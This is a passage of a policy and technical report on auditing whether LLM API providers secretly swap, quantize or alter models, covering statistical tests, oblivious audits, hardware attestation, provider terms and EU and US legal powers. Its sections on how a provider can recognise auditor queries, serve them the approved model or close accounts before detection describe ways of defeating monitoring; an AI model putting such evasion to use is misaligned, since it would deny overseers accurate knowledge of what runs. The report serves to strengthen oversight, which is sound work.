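In the main experiments, the researchers asked the model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages for up to 50 tokens each, and collected about ten answers per prompt. At a threshold of 0.05, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. Watermarking alters word choice so that the provider can later recognise its own text. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected every swap between different models in every trial, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

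In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine providers, all serving Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints differed from the published weights. The researchers accepted two levels of numerical precision as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Every Perplexity endpoint failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. A monitor that had started that summer with a reference sample from Perplexity's API would have treated this version as normal. The result doesn't show what Perplexity had changed, which could have been the sampling settings. Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded the company, but according to the paper, no provider saw the results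 before publication.

Comparing answers position by position makes the test sensitive to formatting. When another team ran the test on Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face, it reported a difference in every trial. The API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the later characters by one place. With the space restored, the test reported a difference in only 21% of trials.

### The rank-based uniformity test

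That team, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor can use ordinary questions and never has to repeat one. The test works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the API 100 prompts taken from real conversations, each once.
2. The auditor's trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times.
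3. The copy scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. For each token, it finds the token's rank among all possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely, and takes the logarithm. The score is the average. An answer whose three tokens rank 1, 1 and 8 scores (0 + 0 + 2.08)/3, or 0.69.
4. For each prompt, the auditor finds what fraction of the reference scores lie below the API answer's score, breaking ties at random.

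If the provider runs the approved model, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs another model, they tend to bunch together. The auditor measures the bunching with the Cramér-von Mises statistic. With the n fractions sorted from lowest to highest as r₁ to rₙ, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ )²

For four prompts with fractions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is 0.02. For fractions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² is 0.61, which is above the cutoff of about 0.45 at the 0.05 significance level.

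Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from an altered model and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. A test whose detection rate never exceeded its false-alarm rate would score about 0.05. Both tests used 100 API answers per trial.

| Altered model | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
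| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The rank-based test did better on the 4-bit models, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization. Hidden system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect. The rank-based test scored 0.86 to 0.90 on these prompts, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.75 to 0.82.

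An auditor shouldn't assume that a test's actual false-alarm rate matches its nominal rate. When Zhu and colleagues compared each model with itself on a different type of GPU, the rank-based test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and Model Equality Testing in 8% to 14%, instead of the intended 5%. Over repeated audits, that excess would lead to more false accusations.

Both tests react to added system prompts, so an alarm doesn't prove that the weights have changed. Whether an alarm caused by a system prompt counts as false depends on the regulator's purpose, because a new system prompt can change the behaviour that the regulator approved without changing the weights.

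The published rank-based test gives a single result for a batch of answers, but an auditor could adapt it for continuous monitoring. If the model hasn't changed and the answers are independent, each new fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the auditor can place a fair bet on it. This is exact only if the auditor counts the API's answer as one of the answers being ranked. If a swap put 60% of the fractions in the upper half, an e-detector built for that shift, with an ARL of 87,600 prompts, would take about 565 prompts to detect it, or about 24 days at one prompt an hour.

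### What software tests can establish

Cai and colleagues tested mixtures of answers from two models by running Model Equality Testing on 70-billion-parameter Llama models and their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. This fits the effect of mixing on the MMD. If a share q of the answers comes from the substitute model, the MMD is exactly q² times that of a full swap, so a 20% share leaves only 4% of the original difference.

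Other text-only methods did badly even without mixing. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored almost the same at full precision (78.2%) as at 8 bits (77.8%). Asking models to identify themselves usually produced the name of the model family but no reliable information about size or precision.

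Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test works reliably, across all APIs, against a provider determined to avoid detection. They consider logprobs the strongest software evidence, but not accurate enough, and a provider can stop returning them. The rank-based test had more power than Model Equality Testing in most comparisons, but it doesn't overturn this conclusion, because Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knows how the test works.

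The tests are still useful. Many changes are accidents or undisclosed cost-cutting by companies that don't try to hide them from auditors, and the eleven endpoints that failed in 2024 show that a simple test can find differences. But a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, particularly if the provider would benefit from passing.

### When a provider recognises the auditor

A provider may recognise an auditor's queries and answer them differently from its customers' queries. The test would then correctly find that the auditor is getting the approved model, even if customers are getting a different one. In a similar case reported by Reuters in 2025, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found. The service therefore looked cleaner to the regulators than it was.

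There are several defences, and they differ mainly in how much they require of the provider.

| Defence | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Natural-looking queries | Nothing |
| Ordinary customer accounts | Nothing, if its terms or the law allow such testing |
| Oblivious audit | Answer a large set of questions and run a cryptographic protocol |
| Hardware attestation | Use suitable chips, publish or register its software and issue signed proofs |

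Natural-looking queries suit the rank-based test best. Hourly requests for the single letter "x", or bursts of one-token prompts, don't look like normal use. Ordinary accounts help because even a natural question reveals the auditor if it comes from an account in a regulator's name. Some authorities may make undercover purchases for this purpose. Spreading probes over several accounts also helps with sticky routing.

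In an oblivious audit, the provider knows an audit is taking place but not which answers the auditor reads. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposed the method for checking whether a yes-or-no classifier treats two groups equally. In an ordinary audit with 400 questions split evenly between the groups, a provider could hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

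In this protocol, the provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate questions. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest, so that it can't alter them later. The auditor then picks a random subset and retrieves those answers through private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone read a database entry without revealing which one. The subset includes a few "canaries", questions for which the auditor already knows the model's usual answer, perhaps from the public API, so a changed answer to one of them exposes the manipulation.

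In a simulation on criminal-justice data, a provider tried to hide half of a racial gap in its model's predictions. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 questions, the provider had to change 39 answers, and 50 canaries caught it 68% of the time. When the answers were hidden in a set of 2,778, the provider changed 156, and the canaries caught it 90% of the time.

The improvement depends on how sure the provider wants to be of passing. The 156 changes removed the whole gap, so the provider would probably pass. A provider that accepts an even chance of passing could make about 78 changes, or 2.8% of the candidate set, the same proportion as in the ordinary audit. The canaries would then catch it about as often as before. Godinot and colleagues prove that a certain number of changes is enough to pass with high probability, but not that the provider needs that many.

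Applying the method to model swaps would be harder. A provider could run the approved model on the entire candidate set and serve customers a different one. The auditor would have to use the canaries to detect this, but a language model's answers vary, so one mismatch would prove little. The auditor would need to compare the audit answers statistically with the answers customers receive, and would again have to collect the customer answers without the provider recognising the queries. Godinot and colleagues describe their protocol as a proof of concept and acknowledge that a provider can still adjust its answers across the whole candidate set.

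### Hardware attestation

Attestation replaces statistical evidence with a record signed by the chip. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware computes a hash of the software and model weights loaded there and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. The auditor compares this hash with the approved model's. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, rather than the hosting company as with Replicate's content hashes.

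Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100, a GPU that supports this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, it reduced output by 15%. This slowdown seems acceptable for a busy service, but the test covered only a small model on a single chip. Anthropic divides its models among dozens of chips or more and uses processors from Amazon and Google as well as NVIDIA.

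The provider must also let outsiders verify the software that runs the model. If that software is secret, the auditor can see that its hash has stayed the same but not what it does. For closed models, someone the regulator trusts would have to inspect the weights and register their hash. The proof must also cover every server that answers customers, because a provider that attests only some of its servers can still send traffic to the others. Customers' software should therefore refuse answers from any server without a valid proof.

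Attestation would have helped with only some of Anthropic's faults in 2025. Servers set up for the longer context window might have shown a different hash, which would have revealed the misrouting. The faulty token-selection code, however, was an intended release, so Anthropic would presumably have registered its hash as legitimate. An auditor would still have had to test the outputs to discover the fault.

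## Provider terms of service and the problem of consent

Hardware attestation works only if the provider takes part, whereas testing through an ordinary paid account requires little more than a payment card and an API key. But the provider writes the account's contract and can close the account.

An auditor needs the provider's permission, because its right to send requests normally comes from the contract, but it also needs a test that the provider can neither recognise nor stop. Asking for permission tells the provider who is testing, and the provider can usually withdraw permission later. An auditor that doesn't ask can keep the test secret, but it may be breaking the contract and could lose its account halfway through the test.

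A provider that recognises the auditor's requests can send them to the approved model, which dilutes the evidence just as partial substitution does. If it recognises half of them, an hourly monitor takes about 6 days instead of 31 hours to detect the large change in the running example. If it recognises all of them, the auditor will never detect the swap.

A provider can also stop a test that is working. It has a copy of every answer it sends, so if it knows the auditor's method, it can calculate the auditor's score and close the account before the score reaches the threshold. The evidence collected by then remains valid, and the auditor can carry the score over to a new account if the provider allows one.

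### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Auditors would have less need for secret tests if providers published enough to link the model in use to the evaluated model. The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) measures whether they do. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API and seven hosts, with 29 questions for the first group and four more for the hosts. One person scored all the answers using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not independently rescore the companies.

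| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot an alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider link an API answer to the evaluated model | 0 of 9 |
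| Discloses which snapshot runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Anthropic is the only provider that names the evaluated snapshot, and it does so only partly. Some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some with the safeguards removed.

The nine providers earned an average of 44% of the available points. OpenAI earned the most points, 23 of 37, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere had the highest percentage by a small margin, with 22 of the 35 points that applied to it. Cohere also has the strictest ban on outside testing, so a provider can score well on disclosure while forbidding anyone to check what it discloses.

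### Do the contracts forbid monitoring?

Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking: Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. Only Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five ban using their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that this ban could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The scorecard gives both kinds of clause the same score, although they affect an independent auditor very differently.

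Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) bars access "for purposes of monitoring its availability, performance or functionality", as well as for benchmarking. That describes an auditor's monitor almost exactly, and the sentence makes no exception for testers who build nothing. Cohere's *Terms of Use* (2022) contain nearly the same words. The ban on benchmarking also applies to customers who reach Cohere's models through Microsoft's Azure (Cohere, 2025) or buy through cloud marketplaces (Cohere, 2026).

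Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model. They also bar customers from reselling, reverse engineering or duplicating the service, or helping anyone else do so. A monitor that counts how often answer A appears does none of these things. The *Anthropic Commercial Terms* page on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, dates the contract to June 2025 and had recorded no change by October 2026.

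Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also prohibit developing competing models and trying to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate" any part of the service. ConductAtlas' later summary, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, lists the same two bans.

In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI prohibited customers from using outputs to develop competing AI models, with an exception for classifiers that customers keep to themselves. The small network in Richter and colleagues' behavioural test would probably have been allowed, since it only helps to tell two sets of answers apart. According to ConductAtlas, a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026.

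The bans on reverse engineering are a greater risk to auditors. OpenAI's 2025 definition of the term included attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, algorithms and systems. A test that reports only that the outputs have changed seems safe, but investigating whether the new outputs come from a quantized copy or a different model is closer to what the clause forbids.

Of these four providers, only Cohere clearly forbids a monitor that builds no competing product. But the provider is the first to interpret its contract. Anthropic, for example, may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, and it accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes. A regulator that opens an ordinary account may have no more protection. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave government bodies only the rights that other customers had, except where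 the law required more.

Abraham and Bucknall cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to withdraw OpenAI's API access under a clause on competing products. They note that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. However, Anthropic told WIRED at the time that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI is also a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat an independent auditor. It does show that a provider will enforce such a clause, even against a large, well-known customer.

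### How a provider can end the test

The four providers reserve different powers to cut off a customer. The Google entry comes from a clause quoted by ConductAtlas.

| Provider | When it may cut off access |
|---|---|
| Cohere | At any time, for any reason |
| Anthropic | With 30 days' notice, for any reason, or at once if it suspects a violation |
| Google | If the customer breaks its policies, or while it investigates suspected misconduct |
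| OpenAI (May 2025 terms) | After a violation, in a security emergency or if the law requires it |

In thirty days, an hourly monitor can catch the large change in the running example but not the small one, so an auditor who receives notice should probe more often.

An auditor should record and publish each account closure, even though a closure doesn't show that the provider has swapped its model. Otherwise, a provider could end an unwelcome test without anyone noticing.

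### What each kind of monitoring needs

The monitoring methods differ in how many requests they make and how easily a provider could recognise them.

| Method | Requests | Special requirement | How easily a provider could recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 1 an hour | Logprobs | Easily, from the repeated "x" |
| B3IT | 15 an hour, after a search of up to about 1,500 | First token of the output, at temperature zero | Easily, especially during the search |
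| Stability Monitor | 800 every few hours | None | Fairly easily, because the prompts never change |
| Behavioural test | 1 a round | The certified model or its stored answers | Less easily, because each round can use a new prompt |
| Rank-based test | 100 an audit | A trusted copy of the weights | With difficulty, because it asks each ordinary question only once |

All five also need steady access, permission to automate requests, and the right to store and publish results. They work best when the provider doesn't know which accounts belong to an auditor, and when the auditor has notice of planned changes.

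Cohere may limit the number of requests at its own discretion and change its API without notice. Either action could interrupt monitoring even if the account stays open.

Automation is rarely a problem on an API, which exists so that programs can send requests, but it can be on a chatbot. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms bars automated access unless the user has an API key or the company explicitly allows it. An auditor can't monitor the API instead, because none of the seven providers with chatbots discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses. To monitor a chatbot under such terms, the auditor would need the provider's permission or people to type the questions.

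Anthropic gives customers ownership of their outputs, as OpenAI did in its 2025 agreement, so an auditor can keep a reference sample. Cohere's 2022 terms, however, forbid customers from publishing "Content" or storing a significant portion of it, and the definition seems broad enough to include the model's outputs.

Provider terms can make it harder to publish a finding than to store the evidence for it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbade customers to put the company's name on their websites or in their media without written permission. The clause was probably meant for advertising, but read literally, it would stop an auditor who is a customer from naming OpenAI in a published result. Cohere's 2025 agreement forbids using the service in a way that harms the company's reputation, with no exception for true findings.

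An auditor can keep an account unannounced without lying, for example by using the real name of a company that the provider doesn't associate with auditing. But OpenAI required accurate account details, and Anthropic can ask customers to verify who they are and what they use the service for, in which case an honest answer would reveal the audit. Anthropic may also publicly name its customers unless they opt out, so the auditor should opt out at the start.

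Spreading probes over several accounts may also violate a provider's terms. Cohere's 2022 terms allowed only one account per user. OpenAI prohibited customers from buying API keys from others or circumventing usage limits, so an auditor could not borrow keys or use extra accounts to get around a limit.

Notice of planned changes would help an auditor explain alarms. In 2025 OpenAI promised to notify customers when an update materially reduced what the service could do. That leaves out many swaps, including one that makes a model more capable but less safe. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that don't depend on whether the service gets worse:

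- If a provider changes a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, it records the change publicly within a fixed time.
- If the model's behaviour drifts beyond a set threshold on a large collection of prompts, the provider updates its documentation.
- If the model gains a dangerous capability, or its abilities or refusals change substantially, the provider evaluates it again.

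They offer example thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that a provider could keep a model stable on the test prompts while it drifts elsewhere. Outside monitoring would still be needed to find changes that a provider left out of its records.

Notice also gives an auditor time to collect answers from an old model before the provider retires it. Sometimes another host keeps the model available for longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. An auditor who missed Anthropic's deadline could still have collected answers from Bedrock, although a model's answers may differ between hosts.

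### Conversations with real users

An auditor could study conversations between the model and its ordinary users, so that the provider has no auditor's questions to recognise and answer differently. But these conversations contain other people's information, so permission to test the API doesn't give the auditor a right to read them.

The provider usually can't hand over customers' prompts and outputs on its own authority either. Anthropic treats this data as its business customers' confidential information, as OpenAI did in 2025. Both allow disclosure when the law requires it, but otherwise only to people such as employees and agents who need the information and must keep it confidential. Cohere's 2025 agreement also lets it share API data with other companies that provide services to it. An auditor hired by Cohere might qualify, but would then depend on Cohere's consent.

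Users can instead donate their own conversations. A business that offers a chatbot may own the outputs under its contract, but that doesn't mean the people who typed the questions have agreed to share them. Their conversations may also mention relatives, patients or colleagues who haven't consented. In the European Union, an auditor who processes personal data needs consent or another legal basis, such as a public-interest task assigned by law. Health information and other sensitive data are subject to stricter rules.

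Even with everyone's consent, donated conversations make a poor input for a changepoint test. Volunteers may not resemble other users, and what they ask changes over time. If students start asking about exams in May, the answers will change even if the model doesn't.

It is better to have volunteers send the auditor's prompts from their own accounts and return only those answers. The auditor then sees no private conversations, and the provider sees requests from ordinary customers. Twenty-four volunteers who each sent one prompt a day would provide as many answers as an hourly monitor. If the provider switched 16% of accounts to a new model, there would be a 98% chance that at least one volunteer's account was among them. The volunteers would still have to follow the provider's terms, including any ban on automation.

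### Why providers set limits

Providers have legitimate reasons to limit how customers use their models. A competitor can train its own model on another company's answers at a fraction of the cost of developing one from scratch. The bans on competing models and model extraction are meant to prevent this.

Most monitors collect almost nothing that would help someone copy a model. Hourly logprob tracking collects 8,760 tokens a year, all in reply to the letter "x", and B3IT collects about 131,000, all in reply to the same five short prompts. The rank-based test is harder to defend because it collects full answers to ordinary questions. The features that keep a provider from recognising it as an audit also make it look more like copying. A provider could deal with this by allowing any customer a modest number of test requests for any purpose.

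The load on a provider's servers is a weaker reason to forbid monitoring. Auditors pay for their requests, and logprob tracking makes 24 a day. Stability Monitor makes 4,800 a day if it takes a fingerprint every four hours, and many auditors doing this could matter to a small host. But a provider can control load with a rate limit, without restricting what the requests are for.

Logprobs have revealed details of models' internal design, so trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold them than to forbid tests that use only text. Text-only tests can still reveal when a provider changes its systems, and some hosts treat that timing as confidential. A regulator could respect that confidentiality by keeping the technical details private and publishing only whether the approval still holds.

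Providers can also fairly object that an alarm may lead to a false accusation. This could have happened at Parasail, where a hardware change caused the alarm. That risk is a reason to require auditors to confirm alarms with new answers and let the provider respond before they publish, but it doesn't justify forbidding the test.

### Safe harbours

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors asked AI companies to commit to two protections for good-faith safety researchers who break a provider's terms. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing these researchers, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep companies from choosing who can evaluate them, the paper proposes letting independent institutions vouch for researchers or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

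In 2026, Abraham and Bucknall proposed a regulatory safe harbour for benchmarking done for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

Long-term monitoring would depend heavily on how a regulator wrote these conditions. If the auditor has to notify the provider before testing, the provider can recognise the auditor's requests. Notice after a confirmed finding would be safer, although the auditor might then need new accounts. Disclosing the method shouldn't mean publishing prompts that are still in use. A strict ban on commercial purposes could exclude firms that charge for audits, including those working for a regulator.

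Protecting accounts raises a similar difficulty, because a provider can't exempt an auditor's accounts from suspension without knowing which ones they are. An independent institution could solve this by holding a confidential list of the accounts. If the provider suspended one, the institution would confirm that it belonged to an auditor and ask the provider to restore it. The provider would learn about that account but not the others, so an auditor with ten accounts could continue monitoring with the other nine.

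A voluntary safe harbour would make testing lawful only while the provider kept its commitment, and a provider planning an undisclosed model change could withdraw it first. A provider could not withdraw a safe harbour imposed by a regulator, but that safe harbour would not require the provider to accept the auditor as a customer.

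## Legal power to test without the provider's consent

Some public authorities have stronger powers than a safe harbour would give an auditor. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand access to a model, and two other laws let authorities buy samples under a false name. But these powers often apply to different companies and services than the duties an undisclosed model change might breach.

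### Demanding information and access

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, and another for AI systems, the products that companies build with them. Under *Article 88*, as reproduced by the website Springlex, only the Commission can enforce the rules on models, which it does through its AI Office. A national regulator that suspects an undisclosed model swap can ask the Commission to act but can't start an evaluation itself.

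The Commission would normally begin by asking for information. *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets it request the documentation that a developer must keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. After an alarm, it could ask which weights ran behind an endpoint on each day of the previous month. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, but the Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach.

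Under *Article 92*, from the same European Commission text, the AI Office can test the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It needs one of two grounds:

- The information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer complies.
- It is investigating systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A warning from the Commission's scientific panel is the typical reason, but the AI Office can act without one.

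*Article 101*, also published by the European Commission, allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access. The same maximum applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so developers have a strong reason to answer questions about an alarm truthfully.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and any access that the developer's own employees have. An evaluator could then use the weights as a trusted copy and check which files the servers load. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the API. At a thousand independent probes an hour, a monitor with an ARL of ten years would detect the small change in the running example in under four hours,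 compared with 95 days at one probe an hour.

The Commission can appoint outside experts from a standing list to do this work, but it must first consider their independence, including any contracts with AI providers in at least the past 12 months. An auditor who has monitored endpoints through ordinary paid accounts has such contracts. These should matter much less than paid audit work, but the auditor would be wise to declare them.

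The developer always knows about an Article 92 evaluation in advance, because the Commission must give it reasons and it may object to an expert's lack of independence. The Commission can order the developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, which would keep the test questions out of the developer's records. But the developer would still know which connection the Commission was using and could serve the approved model only there. To guard against this, the Commission could use its official access to obtain the weights or a large reference sample, then compare them with the answers that ordinary customers receive.

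### Standing monitoring or a single inquiry

Article 92 is a poor basis for monitoring that runs for years. The compliance ground applies only after an information request has produced insufficient information. The systemic-risk ground is broader because it requires no suspected breach, and Article 92 sets no maximum length for an evaluation. But the access must suit the evaluation's objectives, and a developer could fairly object to an evaluation that never ended.

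*Article 89* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) is a better basis. Since 2 August 2026, it has allowed the AI Office to "take the necessary actions to monitor" whether developers comply. *Recital 162*, part of the Act's preamble (published by the European Commission), mentions investigations that follow from the results of monitoring. *Recital 164* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) lists evaluations among the tools for investigating possible breaches. Together, these provisions suggest that the AI Office would monitor continuously and evaluate a model when it finds a possible breach.

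The European Commission's implementing rules also provide for a company to share information in real time through an API, and the Commission decides how and for how long. This could include a live feed of hashes of the weights in use, but the company would produce the feed, so the Commission would still have to check it against the outputs.

Article 89 doesn't oblige a developer to accept the AI Office as a customer, and it doesn't mention terms of service. A developer could therefore interrupt the monitoring by closing the AI Office's account, but the Office could then request information and, if necessary, conduct an evaluation.

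### Buying samples under a cover identity

Market surveillance authorities check that products on sale in the EU comply with the law. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024) lets them acquire product samples "including under a cover identity" and inspect and reverse-engineer them to find breaches and obtain evidence. These powers are close to what an auditor of a hosted model needs, and they include the reverse engineering that providers' terms often forbid.

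The AI Act extends this power to AI systems. In the European Commission's text, *Article 74* applies the older regulation's term "product" to every AI system that the Act covers, and authorities may take samples remotely. An official could therefore open a chatbot account under another name and question the chatbot every hour.

For many chatbots, that official would work for the AI Office. *Article 75*, as the European Commission publishes it, gives the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. *Article 75a*, a 2026 amendment reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the AI Office all the sampling powers of a market surveillance authority. The office doesn't have to notify the company until it opens an investigation, and it can use these powers before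 then. It can also appoint outside auditors, order a company to preserve its records and recover enforcement costs from a company that has broken the rules.

It is much less certain whether this power covers a plain API endpoint. Article 74 mentions AI systems but not models. Under the Act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, and an API is one way of putting a model on the market. A developer could therefore argue that its endpoint is only a model. The AI Office could reply that the system prompts, filters and routing around the model make it a system. That reply seems reasonable for an endpoint with many such additions, but an authority shouldn't build a case on it without other evidence.

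Consumer protection authorities have a similar power that avoids this dispute because it covers services. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) lets them make test purchases of goods or services, under a cover identity if necessary, and test what they buy. They can also instruct an outside body, such as a consumer organisation, to gather evidence. The regulation applies even to breaches that ended before enforcement began, so a provider couldn't avoid it by restoring the old model after two days.

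It covers only consumers, defined as people acting outside their trade or profession. Someone who pays for a chatbot for personal use qualifies, but a company that buys API access does not. The breach must also harm consumers across borders within the EU.

Paying for the account can also expose an authority that buys under another name, because EU anti-money-laundering rules require payment companies to send correct details of the payer with each transfer. The Dutch finance minister asked for an exception in June 2024. The European Commission (2024) replied that the rules don't prevent countries from enabling undercover purchases, but that an exception would need careful assessment. It pointed to a review due by June 2027.

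The Commission itself can only coordinate consumer cases. On 11 November 2026 it proposed new powers to investigate large cases directly and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree.

### When a swap breaks a duty

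An authority can penalise a model change only if the change broke a rule, and the AI Act does not forbid a company from replacing a model without telling the public. Article 53 requires the developer to keep its technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date and to give it to the AI Office on request. The developer must also keep current information available for companies that build products on the model. Signatories of the Commission's voluntary code of practice promise to revise their documentation after "relevant changes", including new versions of a model, and to keep the old documentation for ten years.

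Most of this information is confidential. A developer could swap its model, update its files the same day and comply with Article 53 without the public knowing about the change. A breach would be clearer if the model posed systemic risks and the developer had never evaluated the new version, because Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce those risks.

Hosting companies may not have these duties. The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A host that serves another company's model usually does neither. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Quantizing a model takes almost no computing power. The Act also exempts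 many openly released models from the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risks. Most of the suspected changes in the logprob field study were to open-weight models, so much of what an outside monitor detects may not violate the AI Act.

Consumer law covers some of the remaining cases. EU law already bans misleading actions and omissions by any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains these rules and proposes a replacement for them. A company that sold a subscription to one model and secretly served a cheaper one would probably break the current ban, but it might not if it had promised only "our assistant".

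Even where a duty exists, the law is often vague about how large a change must be to trigger it. Abraham and Bucknall point out that AI rules use terms such as "material change" without tying them to any measured difference in behaviour. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" of an AI system as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This definition helps with a hiring tool that had to pass an assessment, but not with a general-purpose model behind an API.

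Abraham and Bucknall would replace these terms with their three triggers, two of which they tie to existing European rules:

| Trigger | Legal consequence | Can an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change in capabilities or refusals | New evaluation under Article 55 | Yes, with a behavioural test |
| Drift on a fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation under the code of practice | Yes, with a statistical monitor |
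| Changed component | Public log entry | Only if the outputs change |

The drift trigger suits a sequential test best, because a regulator could use the threshold as the test's tolerance.

The proposal's list of components includes system prompts, routing rules and tokenizers but leaves out the weights. A company would have to record a one-line edit to a system prompt, but it could quantize or lightly retrain its model without recording that, unless the change crossed one of the other two thresholds. Adding the hash of the weights to the list would fix this and add little work, since the company would only have to record that the hash had changed.

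### Deceptive practices in the United States

American law treats a silent swap mainly as a question of honesty towards customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect a customer's choice. The AI rules that Abraham and Bucknall criticise do not define "material".

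By this standard, charging for DeepSeek V4 Pro while secretly serving V4.1-Flash would very likely be deceptive, because customers choose between the two on quality and price. Changing the model behind a dated snapshot name would also be hard to defend if the provider had promised that the name referred to one fixed model. Changing the model behind an alias would be easier to defend, since customers who have read that the model may change can hardly claim that the change misled them. A swap that made a model less safe without affecting what customers cared about might not be deceptive.

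The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and its investigators have long posed as customers, for example to check whether funeral homes hand out price lists. It has also treated small businesses as consumers, so it could protect some API customers whom the EU's consumer regulation leaves out. But the FTC Act has no equivalent of Article 92's procedure for evaluating a model. For a first breach of Section 5, the agency can usually order a company to stop but not fine it.

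### Continuous assurance by agreement

A company can also agree to an audit that goes deeper than any outside test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent private auditors examine the leading AI companies with secure access to staff and to confidential information such as model internals and records. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model changes. Each finding should therefore state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

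They would occasionally review slow-moving matters in depth, such as a company's safety culture, and add reviews after major releases or incidents. Automated monitoring of API behaviour and system settings would run all the time. For example, a finding that a model rarely helps with cyberattacks could remain valid only while the hash of the weights and the system prompt stayed the same.

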